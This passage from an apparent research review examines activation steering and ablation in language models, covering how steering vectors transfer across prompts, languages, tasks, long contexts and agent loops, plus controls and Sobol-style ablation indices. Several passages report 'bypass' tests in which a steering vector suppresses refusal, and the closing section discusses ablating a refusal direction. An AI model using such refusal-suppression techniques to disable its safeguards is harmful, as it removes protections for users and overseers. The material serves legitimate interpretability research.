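Curveball did better in seven of these eight comparisons. In free text it did better in only three of eight, with one tie. For rudeness in Llama, it raised the trait score by 26 points, while the fixed vector raised it by 86.

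The largest gains came where the fixed vector had almost no effect. In Phi, it moved the behaviours by at most 3 points out of 100, but the tones of voice by 61 to 90. A fixed vector can evidently steer this model, so the near-zero results on behaviours may be due more to the steering strengths or the layer used in that experiment than to curvature. Raval and colleagues also tuned several settings of the curved map for each concept and model. A map of degree 1 would be a closer control because it makes the coordinates flat but keeps the rest of the procedure.

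Some of Curveball's benefit probably came from varying the size of the step. In Llama, Raval and colleagues correlated the length of each step with the distance between that activation and its partner. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours that improved, and −0.42 for corrigibility, which got worse. Four behaviours are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that Curveball helped when it took the largest steps on the activations farthest from their partners. A fixed direction with a variable strength might have done the same.

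Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, trained small additions to the weights of every attention layer. A single set of additions handles many concepts, and the change it makes to the activations depends on the whole context, because attention does. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards specified concepts, the method gave Llama-3.1-8B an overall score of 1.55 out of 2, compared with 1.32 for prompting, the best method already reported for that benchmark. This comparison does not include a fixed vector with the same training, so it shows that the method is useful, but not how much of the improvement comes from depending on the input.

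For 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues measured how closely the average change made by MetaSteer matched the difference-in-means vector. The match was closer for broad changes, such as the language or format of the answer, than for concepts such as how an argument develops. This fits the idea that a fixed vector suits simple global changes. However, as they acknowledge, an average change that doesn't match the difference in means could still be a single fixed direction.

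The cleanest comparison is in Cai and colleagues' work on reasoning, where fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. They then kept a single direction per layer and used a small learned gate to set its strength for each token, which improved the results at all four late layers they tested. Near the output, the gate's values were mostly close to 0 or 1, so in effect it applied the vector to some tokens and not to others.

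The control for the gate's extra parameters replaced the gate with a constant and kept the number of parameters the same. The gain disappeared. But a direction multiplied by a constant is still a fixed vector, and the gate's other parameters do nothing. The control therefore shows that the gate beats a fixed vector, but not whether it does so because it reads the input or because it has more trainable parameters. Feeding the gate an activation from an unrelated token would keep those parameters in use and remove the relevant information.

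Adding more directions to the gate brought further gains, and with 16 directions it performed nearly as well as retraining the whole layer. Variable strength alone therefore improved on a fixed vector but did not recover the full gain from retraining. These comparisons use average scores, which could rise because inputs that already responded gained more. Determining whether the anti-steerable inputs had started to move the right way would require comparing each input's slope before and after the change of method.

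## Tests on new prompts, tasks, conversations and agents

Tan and colleagues point out that success on familiar prompts is evidence only of local linearity. Tests on different prompts are more demanding. These tests also present a practical problem, because researchers usually choose the layer and strength of steering in the original setting, and the best strength may differ elsewhere.

### Added instructions

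The mildest shift keeps the same questions and adds an instruction. In 2024, Tan and colleagues wrote instructions telling their Llama and Qwen models to show more or less of each behaviour in the 40 datasets. In two of their four shifts, they extracted the steering vector from plain prompts and tested it on prompts whose user message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they extracted it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that did the opposite.

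Datasets that were easy to steer before the shift tended to be easy to steer after it, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, since it would still be 1 if the shift halved every slope. The variance of the slopes within a dataset was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen.

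A vector's slope can be lower on new prompts because those prompts are harder to steer with any vector, or because this vector suits them badly. To separate the two causes, Tan and colleagues divided the vector's slope on the new prompts by the slope of a vector extracted from those prompts. Suppose a vector has a slope of 2 on the original prompts and 1 on the new ones. If the vector extracted from the new prompts also has a slope of 1, the ratio is 1, and the original vector works as well on them as the new one. If the new vector has a slope of 2, the ratio is 0.5, and the original vector has half the effect of the new one.

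The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, but the relationship was weak (the ratio's correlation with the difference in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Even a weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

### Other languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly every token but keeps the request the same. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. It treated English as the original setting and Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as the shifted ones. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the target concept, its relevance to the instruction, and its fluency.

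The target concept often still appeared after the change of language, but the side effects were larger, mainly less relevant and less fluent answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so it can fall even if the concept is as clear as before. For example, if the concept rating stays at 2 but the relevance and fluency ratings both drop from 2 to 1, the overall score falls from 2 to 1.2.

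Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its overall score on the same English prompts they used for testing. This may slightly inflate the English results, as they acknowledge, so part of any drop in the other languages may come from the selection rather than the language. In the main comparison, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompting baselines without causing more side effects.

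### Summaries and emails

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors on different writing tasks from the one used to extract them. The vectors covered 36 writing preferences, such as archaic language, rhetorical questions and the style of a tweet. To extract them, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without each trait. They then had the steered models write 125 summaries and 100 emails from source documents.

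Many traits were much stronger or weaker on the new tasks, and they weakened more often in summaries than in emails. In both models, second-person narration and structuring text with headers transferred poorly. Tweet style became much stronger.

Some of these score changes would have happened even if the task had stayed the same. Subbiah and colleagues tried several layers and strengths on five randomly chosen questions and kept the setting with the highest trait score that still gave coherent text. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to fall on any new test. The score for tweet style would tend to rise instead, because it was among the ten weakest traits in both models and had more room to improve.

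The two settings also used different judges and scales. GPT-4.1-mini rated traits from 0 to 100 on the original questions, and GPT-4o rated them from −2 to 2 on the summaries and emails. The transfer gap compares the scores of steered texts, not the changes that steering caused. Chat models often use headers when they answer general questions, so a header vector's score in the first setting may partly reflect headers the model would have written anyway. The results are good evidence that a steering strength tuned on short questions can't be relied on for emails, but weaker evidence about how much the vectors' effects changed.

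### From mathematics to logic and code

In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) found that a vector trained on mathematics carried over to other kinds of reasoning. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if every answer is wrong. One remedy is to add the first half of a worked solution to the prompt as a hint. The hint isn't available when the model is in use, so they trained a vector to replace it.

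They trained the vector to make the answers the model gives with a hint more probable, relative to its ordinary answers, when the prompt contains no hint. The same vector had to serve all 15,000 training questions, so it could not store the solution to any one of them. At each training step, they updated the vector first and then the model's weights. On the training questions, removing the hint lowered the two Qwen models' success rates by 21.3 and 8.1 percentage points, and adding the vector restored 11.1 and 4.5 of those points.

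The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from adding the vector to the trained model. A question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Logic questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.6 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

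All eight results outside mathematics are gains, and three of the four gains in logic are larger than the same model's gain in mathematics. Each comparison uses the same weights with and without the vector, so the model's extra training can't explain the gains.

This is some of the best evidence that a fixed vector can work well beyond its original task. However, the vector was trained together with the model, like the trained vectors of Cai and colleagues in the previous section, and a vector computed as a difference in means may not transfer as well. Variety alone can also raise the score, since eight different attempts are more likely to include a right one than eight similar attempts. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from just disturbing the model.

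### Longer contexts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, varied only the length of the prompt. They hid a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to retrieve it, and steered the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks. Their steering changes attention *queries* instead of the residual stream. An attention head compares the query at the current token with a *key* for each token it can read, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query.

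Adding λr to a query changes the score of token j by

λ(r · k_j)/√d,

where k_j is that token's key and d is the number of coordinates in a key. If the change were the same for every token, the softmax would cancel it. In practice the changes differ, and Luo and colleagues found that steering often moved attention away from the few tokens the model relied on. In one arithmetic problem, the steered model complained that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, which it did.

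An invented example shows why this should get worse in longer texts. Suppose the relevant token's attention score is 12 above that of every other token. It then gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 91% among 16,000. If the same steering vector cuts that lead to 10, the token's share falls to 96% in the short text and 58% in the long one.

The results follow this pattern. The corrected method in the table removes the parts of each vector that most shift attention from important to unimportant tokens. It does this in the 20% of attention heads where the problem is worst. All figures are percentages.

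| Tokens | Retrieval, unsteered | Retrieval, ordinary steering | Retrieval, corrected | Quotation marks, ordinary steering | Quotation marks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| 4,000 | 99.8 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 79.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.3 | 81.7 | 92.1 | 53.8 | 76.5 |
| 16,000 | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 | 36.4 | 71.6 |

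Ordinary steering seems to do almost no harm to retrieval at 1,000 tokens, but at 16,000 it lowers retrieval by 25 points and has its intended effect in only 36% of answers. A second method, which steers the input to the attention layers, had even lower retrieval (55.7% at 16,000 tokens) but kept the quotation marks in 65.8% of answers.

The correction improves both measures at long lengths, which supports the attention-based explanation. But the test covers only one model and one formatting instruction. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys and everything else at once, so the correction would not apply directly there.

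### Long conversations

One reason to expect steering to last longer than a system prompt is that the vector acts on every new token, while the prompt gets farther away as the conversation grows. But the vector's effect depends on the activations it is added to, and these change as the conversation fills with steered text.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, with the same follow-up questions in each. A reply succeeded if a language model judged it at least partly on the concept and at least partly fluent.

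| Method | Success at first reply | Success at twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, a linear map of the activations | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive activation addition, which uses the ordinary difference in means, lost nearly three quarters of its initial success as replies began repeating themselves. It had already failed on most first replies, so the length of the conversation explains only part of its poor result. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted off the concept. With the new method, the share of replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so its success declined because the replies became less fluent. The success measure doesn't check whether a reply answered the question.

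The new method subtracts the average activation over all concepts from the target concept's mean activation, then keeps only the part along directions in which the target concept varies more than the others. This filtering is meant to remove incidental features of the extraction set. To test it, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. Without filtering, the vector pointed largely along the topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and with filtering the similarity was 0.07. Compared with a balanced training set, the score fell by 46% without filtering and 12% with it. An ordinary difference in means can therefore introduce the topic of its extraction set when applied to new prompts.

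In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) found no such advantage over prompting when they steered models toward occupations. They computed vectors for six roles, including two that are hard to tell apart, a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Each vector was the average difference between the model's activations under the role's prompt and under the default prompt on the same questions. In single answers, the vector alone raised the success rate by up to 22.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 7.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At best it matched the role prompt in Qwen, and it trailed the prompt by about 20 points in Llama.

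In Qwen, the steered role faded over 30 turns at a rate that didn't reliably differ from the prompted role's. Using the prompt and the vector together made the role stronger at first, but this advantage disappeared. In Llama, the role was weaker with the vector alone than with the prompt throughout.

The weakness in Llama wasn't due to unstable vectors. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each vector 30 times, and in both models every extraction was closest to its own role. Vectors built from questions inside an occupation's field also agreed with those built from questions outside it.

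### Agents and the dose-response curve

An agent works in a loop of calling tools and reading the results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in single-turn chat with steering in a loop where the model alternated written reasoning with calls to dummy tools. Pinto argues that dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at the same strength, a common way to report such comparisons, hides what has changed.

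A *dose-response curve* plots a response against the dose, here the steering strength. The curve is usually S-shaped, and four numbers describe it: the response at zero dose, the response it approaches at high doses, its steepness, and its midpoint, the dose that produces half of the full change. A lower midpoint means higher *potency*. *Efficacy* is the largest effect that any dose can produce.

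Suppose the effect in chat at dose d is d²/(d² + 10²), with a midpoint of 10 and a largest effect of 1. In the agent, suppose the midpoint is 5, but the largest effect is 0.8 because the agent already shows the behaviour in 20% of unsteered runs.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

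The agent seems to amplify steering almost threefold at dose 2 and to weaken it at dose 40. Both ratios are correct, but neither shows that potency doubled while efficacy fell by a fifth.

Real models behaved the same way. In all five cases where Pinto could check, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. It ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B in one test, and from 0.07 up to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. At particular doses, these two cases gave almost the same ratio (1.04 and 1.00), although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

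The next table gives the midpoints. In the "bypass" tests the vector suppresses refusal, and in the "induce" tests it produces the target behaviour. The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across them.

| Model and test | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
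| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

Three of the five models needed clearly less steering as agents than in chat. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. Llama needed more, but this result is less certain because its confidence interval includes zero when the analysis excludes the highest doses. A strength calibrated in chat would be too high for most of these agents, and perhaps too low for Llama.

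The two curves levelled off at heights within 0.013 of each other. Pinto rightly doesn't conclude that steering can have the same maximum effect in both settings. In the bypass tests, the curve levels off when refusals reach zero, however many there were to remove. The text may also become useless before the curve reaches its plateau.

A fitted curve can be misleading, as in an induce test of OLMo-2-7B that Pinto excluded. The agent's response rose to nearly 1 at dose 30 and dropped to about 0 at dose 43, after the text had lost coherence. The fitted midpoint was 20 units higher in the agent than in chat, but the measured responses crossed the halfway level at a dose about 4 units lower in the agent.

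Activation length could explain some of the shifts, but not the Llama result. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, and a fixed vector turns shorter activations further. This could make agents more sensitive, but it would do so in every model. The shifts could also arise because the vectors came from chat prompts, but the midpoint still moved the same way when Pinto extracted vectors from agent prompts in one model.

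Attempts to predict the shift in advance have not worked so far. Pinto had registered a forecast that Gemma would need more steering when acting as an agent, but it needed 38% less. Billa's logit-lens accuracy indicated where steering works within one setting. However, it predicted the shifts of four model families much less accurately than their average did.

### Relabelled answers

Changing how a model must express its answer can test what a vector represents. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used *function vectors*, which combine the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels without changing the task. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B followed the assignment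 on 93.3% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 70.3%.

Let g0 be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g1 the same effect when label 1 is correct. A vector that stood for "the correct answer" would reverse with the labels, giving +1 and −1, for example. A vector tied to the literal label would give +1 both times. Two averages separate these possibilities:

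S = (g0 − g1)/2 and T = (g0 + g1)/2.

S is the part that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with the label. In Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09, so g0 was about −1.41 and g1 about −0.78. The vectors pushed the model towards label 1 whether or not that label was correct. In Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23, so the vectors had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and pushed the model towards label 0 when it was wrong.

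The effect did not reverse with the correct label in either model, and on average the vectors moved both models slightly away from the correct label. Llama's difficulty with the relabelling isn't the cause, since S was even more negative on the pairs that the unsteered models solved under both assignments. The test rules out a general signal for the correct answer, but the vectors came from prompts that the model answers in words, so they could still contain a signal for the task that works only in that format.

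The effective vectors were also much larger than natural changes in activations. They were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations on a prompt that demonstrates the task and on one with shuffled examples. When shortened to the length of that typical difference, they had less than 2% of the effect of patching in the activations from the correct prompt at every later layer.

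An averaged direction did generalize in another experiment by Shih and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. Part of the state was a single bit, and they computed a small set of directions from the differences between mean activations for its two values. Changing the bit along these directions, without altering the written text, made the model apply the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind did so in about 2%. When the next move was different, the model's answer changed to match. This model had been trained to write down the state and reuse it, which can't be assumed of models in ordinary steering experiments.

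### What random vectors can rule out

Adding any large enough vector will change a model's output, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Shih and colleagues also made stricter comparisons. Each entry below gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of patching at every later layer.

| Vector, all at the same length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
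| Steering vector for the task | 54 | 82 |
| Random direction | 18 | −32 |
| Steering vector for another task | 67 | −3 |
| Average natural change in activation | 61 | 9 |

The steering vector beats the random direction in both models. In Llama it also beats the other controls, so its effect depends on its particular direction. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task works at least as well as the steering vector. A researcher who used only the random control would have concluded that both steering vectors were specific to their tasks.

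Random vectors are weak controls because activation space has so many dimensions. Qwen's residual stream has 3,584, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.02. A random vector therefore has almost no component along the directions that later layers use. As a better control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the training examples between the two groups before taking the difference in means. The resulting vector reflects how real activations vary, but not the concept.

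A steering vector no better than random would still beat all of five random vectors one time in six, and reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 random vectors. Pinto used at least five per test. The registered rules required each steering vector to beat the random ones in chat before the analysis went further, but Pinto found afterwards that this check had never run. Applying it would have removed one test, which showed no clear shift.

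Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested role vectors using a random vector and two checks of specificity. They scored each answer against the criteria for all six occupations and asked a judge that didn't know the intended role to identify it. These checks can distinguish a vector for lawyers from one that merely makes answers sound more professional.

A comparison with random vectors supports conclusions only about the setting in which it was run. A steering vector that outperforms random ones in short chats could have no advantage in long conversations, where repeatedly adding any vector may damage the text.

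### Other models

Most of these studies used two or three models with under 15 billion parameters. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa (which contrasts the predictions of different layers) on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The study didn't test differences in means, so the result doesn't apply directly to them, but it shows that a method's success on the few models in its original paper is a poor guide to its success on other models.

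Changing the prompts makes results from one model less informative about another. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the two models' steerabilities fell from 0.77 to 0.59 when the instructions changed.

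## What ablation shows, and on which inputs

Researchers ablate a component to find out what a model does without it. Later layers always receive some value in place of the component's output, and the choice of that value can change the measured effect by a factor of several. It can also change which components look important.

### Four replacement values

Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half. Later layers square this number to get the logit difference, which is therefore 1 or 25.

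| Replacement | Value | Mean squared change in the logit difference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 313 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | 3 | 160 | What happens if it always gives its average output? |
| Resampled | 1 or 5, at random | 288 | What happens if it responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | 3.6 | 144 | How well can the rest of the model do without its information? |

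The optimal value is the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average. Here it is the square root of 13, which makes the logit difference 13, halfway between 1 and 25.

Zero ablation has the largest effect because zero lies outside the component's usual range. Resampling uses only values that the component produces, but half the time the value belongs to the other kind of prompt. Its effect is exactly twice that of optimal ablation, for the same reason that Jansen's estimator divides by twice the variance. Of these replacements, resampling corresponds most closely to a Sobol index.

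The mean and the optimal value also depend on which prompts the researcher averages over. Suppose every prompt in a study should be completed with a person's name, and one component signals that the next word is a name. The component's output is nearly the same on all these prompts, so replacing it with its mean over them changes almost nothing, and the component looks unimportant. Replacing it with a mean taken over general text would remove the signal, and the effect could be large.

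### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model's predictions. *Deletion* removes information that the component had computed about the prompt, and *spoofing* inserts false information, such as a name from another prompt. False information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It can also conflict with the outputs of other components, creating a combination that never arose in training.

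Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces an activation with a constant, which starts at the mean and is adjusted by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original model's. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over possible constants, and none of them does less damage than the best one.

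Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*. In this task the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They measured the effect of ablating each attention head and MLP layer (the feed-forward part of a layer). For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation.

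The ranking of components changed as well. As a reference, Li and Janson used *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. However, counterfactual ablation requires suitable paired prompts for each task, and these may not exist for general behaviours.

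The choice of replacement value can also affect where a fact seems to be stored. In one experiment on GPT-2-XL, researchers hid the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original output of a few layers at a time. When they hid the subject with random noise, as earlier work had done, the best group of five attention layers recovered 20% of the lost probability of the right answer. With an optimal constant, the best group recovered 43%. Groups centred on a range of middle layers recovered 7.0% on average with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The apparent importance was therefore concentrated in fewer layers when they used the constant.

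Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from other replacements to spoofing. This follows from their definitions, but optimal ablation can also understate a component's role. They fit the constant to the task's prompts, so it can carry whatever those prompts have in common, like the signal for a name in the earlier example. As they acknowledge, the constant may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the model could perform on those prompts without the component, which may differ from how much the model relies on it in an ordinary run.

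### Averaged gradients

Estimating importance from gradients takes less compute than ablation, since one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation. Li and Janson argue that these estimates remain local even when averaged over many inputs, and can be inaccurate in a highly nonlinear model.

Suppose the logit difference equals a component's output up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the component outputs between 2 and 4 on every prompt, the gradient is always zero, and so is its average over any number of prompts. But replacing the output with zero lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. The average covers the whole range of prompts but only tiny changes to each activation, whereas ablation makes a large change. The averaged gradient matrices used to find active subspaces have the same limitation.

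### Swapping and zeroing the same component

*Beyond Importance* (June 2026) introduced Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, which applies two replacements to each component and compares the results. Each layer has two components, its attention part and its MLP part, so GPT-2 small has 24 and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56. The output Y is the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one.

For each prompt, the researchers pick a *donor*, another prompt for the same task. They run the original prompt with the component's output at the last token swapped for its output on the donor, then run it again with that output set to zero. This gives two indices:

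S_swap = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / [2·V(Y)]

S_zero = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / [2·V(Y)].

Their difference, δ = S_swap − S_zero, is positive if the wrong content does more damage than no content. The researchers interpret a positive δ as a sign that the component carries content specific to the prompt, and a negative δ as a sign that the computation depends on the component being present, whatever its exact content.

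The experiment used 500 matched pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: recalling facts, indirect object identification, and continuing a repeated sequence (*induction*). Each donor was one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in the size of each layer's direct contribution to the answer. This was meant to keep the swapped values realistic while letting the content differ.

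In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer had the highest swap index on factual recall, 0.181, compared with a zero index of about 0.078. For instance, the model correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the researchers replaced this layer's output with its output from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place, "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the possible next tokens.

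To find out what information the layer carries, they made pairs that shared a subject, a relation (such as "is a citizen of") or neither. The swap index was 0.214 for pairs that shared neither, 0.172 for pairs that shared a subject and 0.081 for pairs that shared a relation, so the layer mostly carries information about the relation. The tenth attention layer showed the opposite pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the pairs shared a subject.

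In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer had the largest swap index, but zeroing it did more damage than swapping it. The first MLP layer was among the top three, and its swap index was 5.4 times its zero index, the highest ratio in either model.

### Why the rankings differ

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranks 1st of 24 by swap index, but 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by AtP*. Direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the answer's logit, and AtP* uses gradients to approximate patching. *Beyond Importance* presents the difference in rank as evidence that scores based on deletion miss components that carry content.

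At least part of the gap has simpler explanations. Direct logit attribution leaves out everything that later layers do with a component's output. When the researchers held the later layers' outputs at their original values, 82% of the swap's squared effect disappeared, so direct attribution misses most of this layer's influence. AtP* relies on gradients, which can miss the effects of large changes.

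The zero-ablation ranking may differ from the swap-index ranking because the two scores treat the sign of a change differently. If the zero-ablation score is the average fall in the logit difference, as in the paper's pruning test, rises on some prompts cancel falls on others. The swap index squares each change, so nothing cancels. When the researchers used mean ablation, which involves no swapping, and squared the changes, the first MLP layer again ranked first. Squaring may therefore account for much of the difference from zero ablation.

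The comparison between the two indices also has a built-in factor of two. Suppose the logit difference is a sum of independent contributions with a total variance of 4, and the table's component contributes one of two equally likely values.

| Component adds | Swap index | Zero index | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| 4 or 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1 |

In the first row, swapping changes the contribution by 2 half the time, while zeroing always changes it by 1. The mean squared change is 2 for swapping and 1 for zeroing. The swap index is therefore twice the zero index, even though wrong content does no special harm in a plain sum. The second row has the same variation plus a constant 3, which swapping preserves and zeroing removes. In a sum like this, the sign of δ shows whether the varying part of a component's contribution is larger than the constant part, and the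 ratio of the swap index to the zero index can't exceed 2.

The ratio of 2.3 for GPT-2 small's first MLP layer is therefore only slightly above what simple addition could produce. Qwen's ratio of 5.4 is much stronger evidence that the later layers respond badly to the wrong content in particular.

A pruning test also supports the swap ranking, though it gives higher accuracy than the zero ranking only when very few components remain. The researchers kept the two highest-ranked components of GPT-2 small, set the other 22 to zero at the last token, and asked the model to choose between two answers. Accuracy was 70.0% with the swap ranking and 57.4% with the zero ranking, compared with 91.2% for the intact model. With four components, the zero ranking was slightly more accurate (78.0% to 75.4%), and with eight, the two were almost equal. With eight, the swap ranking still preserved more of the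 original logit difference (76% to 64%).

### An index above 1

A true total index is a share of variance, so it can't exceed 1. The researchers treat an estimate above 1 as a sign that the replacement has pushed the model into states that ordinary prompts don't produce, and they exclude such components from interpretation. In GPT-2 small, the estimate exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of component and task, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. In one induction prompt, swapping the first MLP layer's output moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th in the model's ranking of next words, and words from the donor prompt took several of the top places.

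The warning is less informative for zeroing than for swapping. Removing a constant contribution can change the output by any amount, however little the output normally varies, so the zero index is not limited to 1. In the second row of the table, it is 1.25 even though the model is a plain sum.

An index below 1 doesn't show that a replacement was realistic either. The denominator is the variance of the unmodified output, so adding very easy and very hard prompts to the dataset lowers every index without making any replacement more realistic.

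### When activations depend on each other

Sobol indices assume that factors vary independently, but each layer of a transformer computes its output from the layers before it. A swap therefore combines one component's output on the donor with earlier outputs from the original prompt, which may never occur together naturally. *Beyond Importance* proves a limit on the resulting error:

|S − S*| ≤ (16·B·e₁ + 3·e₂) / v.

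S is the index that the swap would give with unlimited data, and S* is the ideal index for independent components with the same individual distributions. B is the largest possible size of the output, and v is a lower bound on its variance in the ideal case. The swap error, e₁, measures how far a real swap departs from a clean redraw of the component. The dependence error, e₂, measures how much the dependence between components changes the variances. Choosing similar donors reduces e₁ but not e₂.

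The researchers checked the formula on a small artificial network where they could compute both errors, and it held in all 16 settings that met its conditions. In a real language model, nobody knows e₁ or e₂, and the limit can be too loose to be useful. For example, B = 10, v = 4, e₁ = 0.02 and e₂ = 0.5 satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the limit on the error is then 1.2, which is more than the range of the index.

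The dependence may also be strong. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer often almost fully determine one neuron's value, so nearly any intervention creates a combination the model would never produce by itself. They conclude that an unusual value is a problem only if it misleads later layers, since some unusual values make no difference to those layers.

### One task and one set of donors

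A component's role can reverse between tasks. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer has a δ of +0.103 on factual recall and −0.122 on indirect object identification. The tenth attention layer has the largest positive δ on indirect object identification, +0.446. The researchers therefore define a component's role relative to a task, a set of donors and an output.

The index also varied greatly within factual recall. Among 22 relations, the first MLP layer's swap index was 0.93 for one and 0.57 for another, but 0.10 or less for half of them. The overall figure of 0.181 therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains.

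Within the same task, the choice of donor made little difference to the first MLP layer. Its index stayed between 0.12 and 0.19 whether the researchers used the most similar prompt, one of the 100 most similar or a random one. Donors from a different task, indirect object identification, gave 0.196, also close to the original. For the tenth attention layer, however, these donors nearly doubled the index, from 0.044 to 0.083. Replacing the donor's output with random noise gave 0.101 for the first MLP layer, so a good part of that layer's sensitivity doesn't require real content from another prompt.

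All of these results concern one-word answers and changes at the last token. A component could have a different role earlier in the prompt, for example where the subject's name appears.

### The refusal direction

Directional ablation raises the same question about replacement values, because a value of zero along the direction may not be typical of either group of prompts. Ablating a refusal direction can therefore disrupt how the model processes harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

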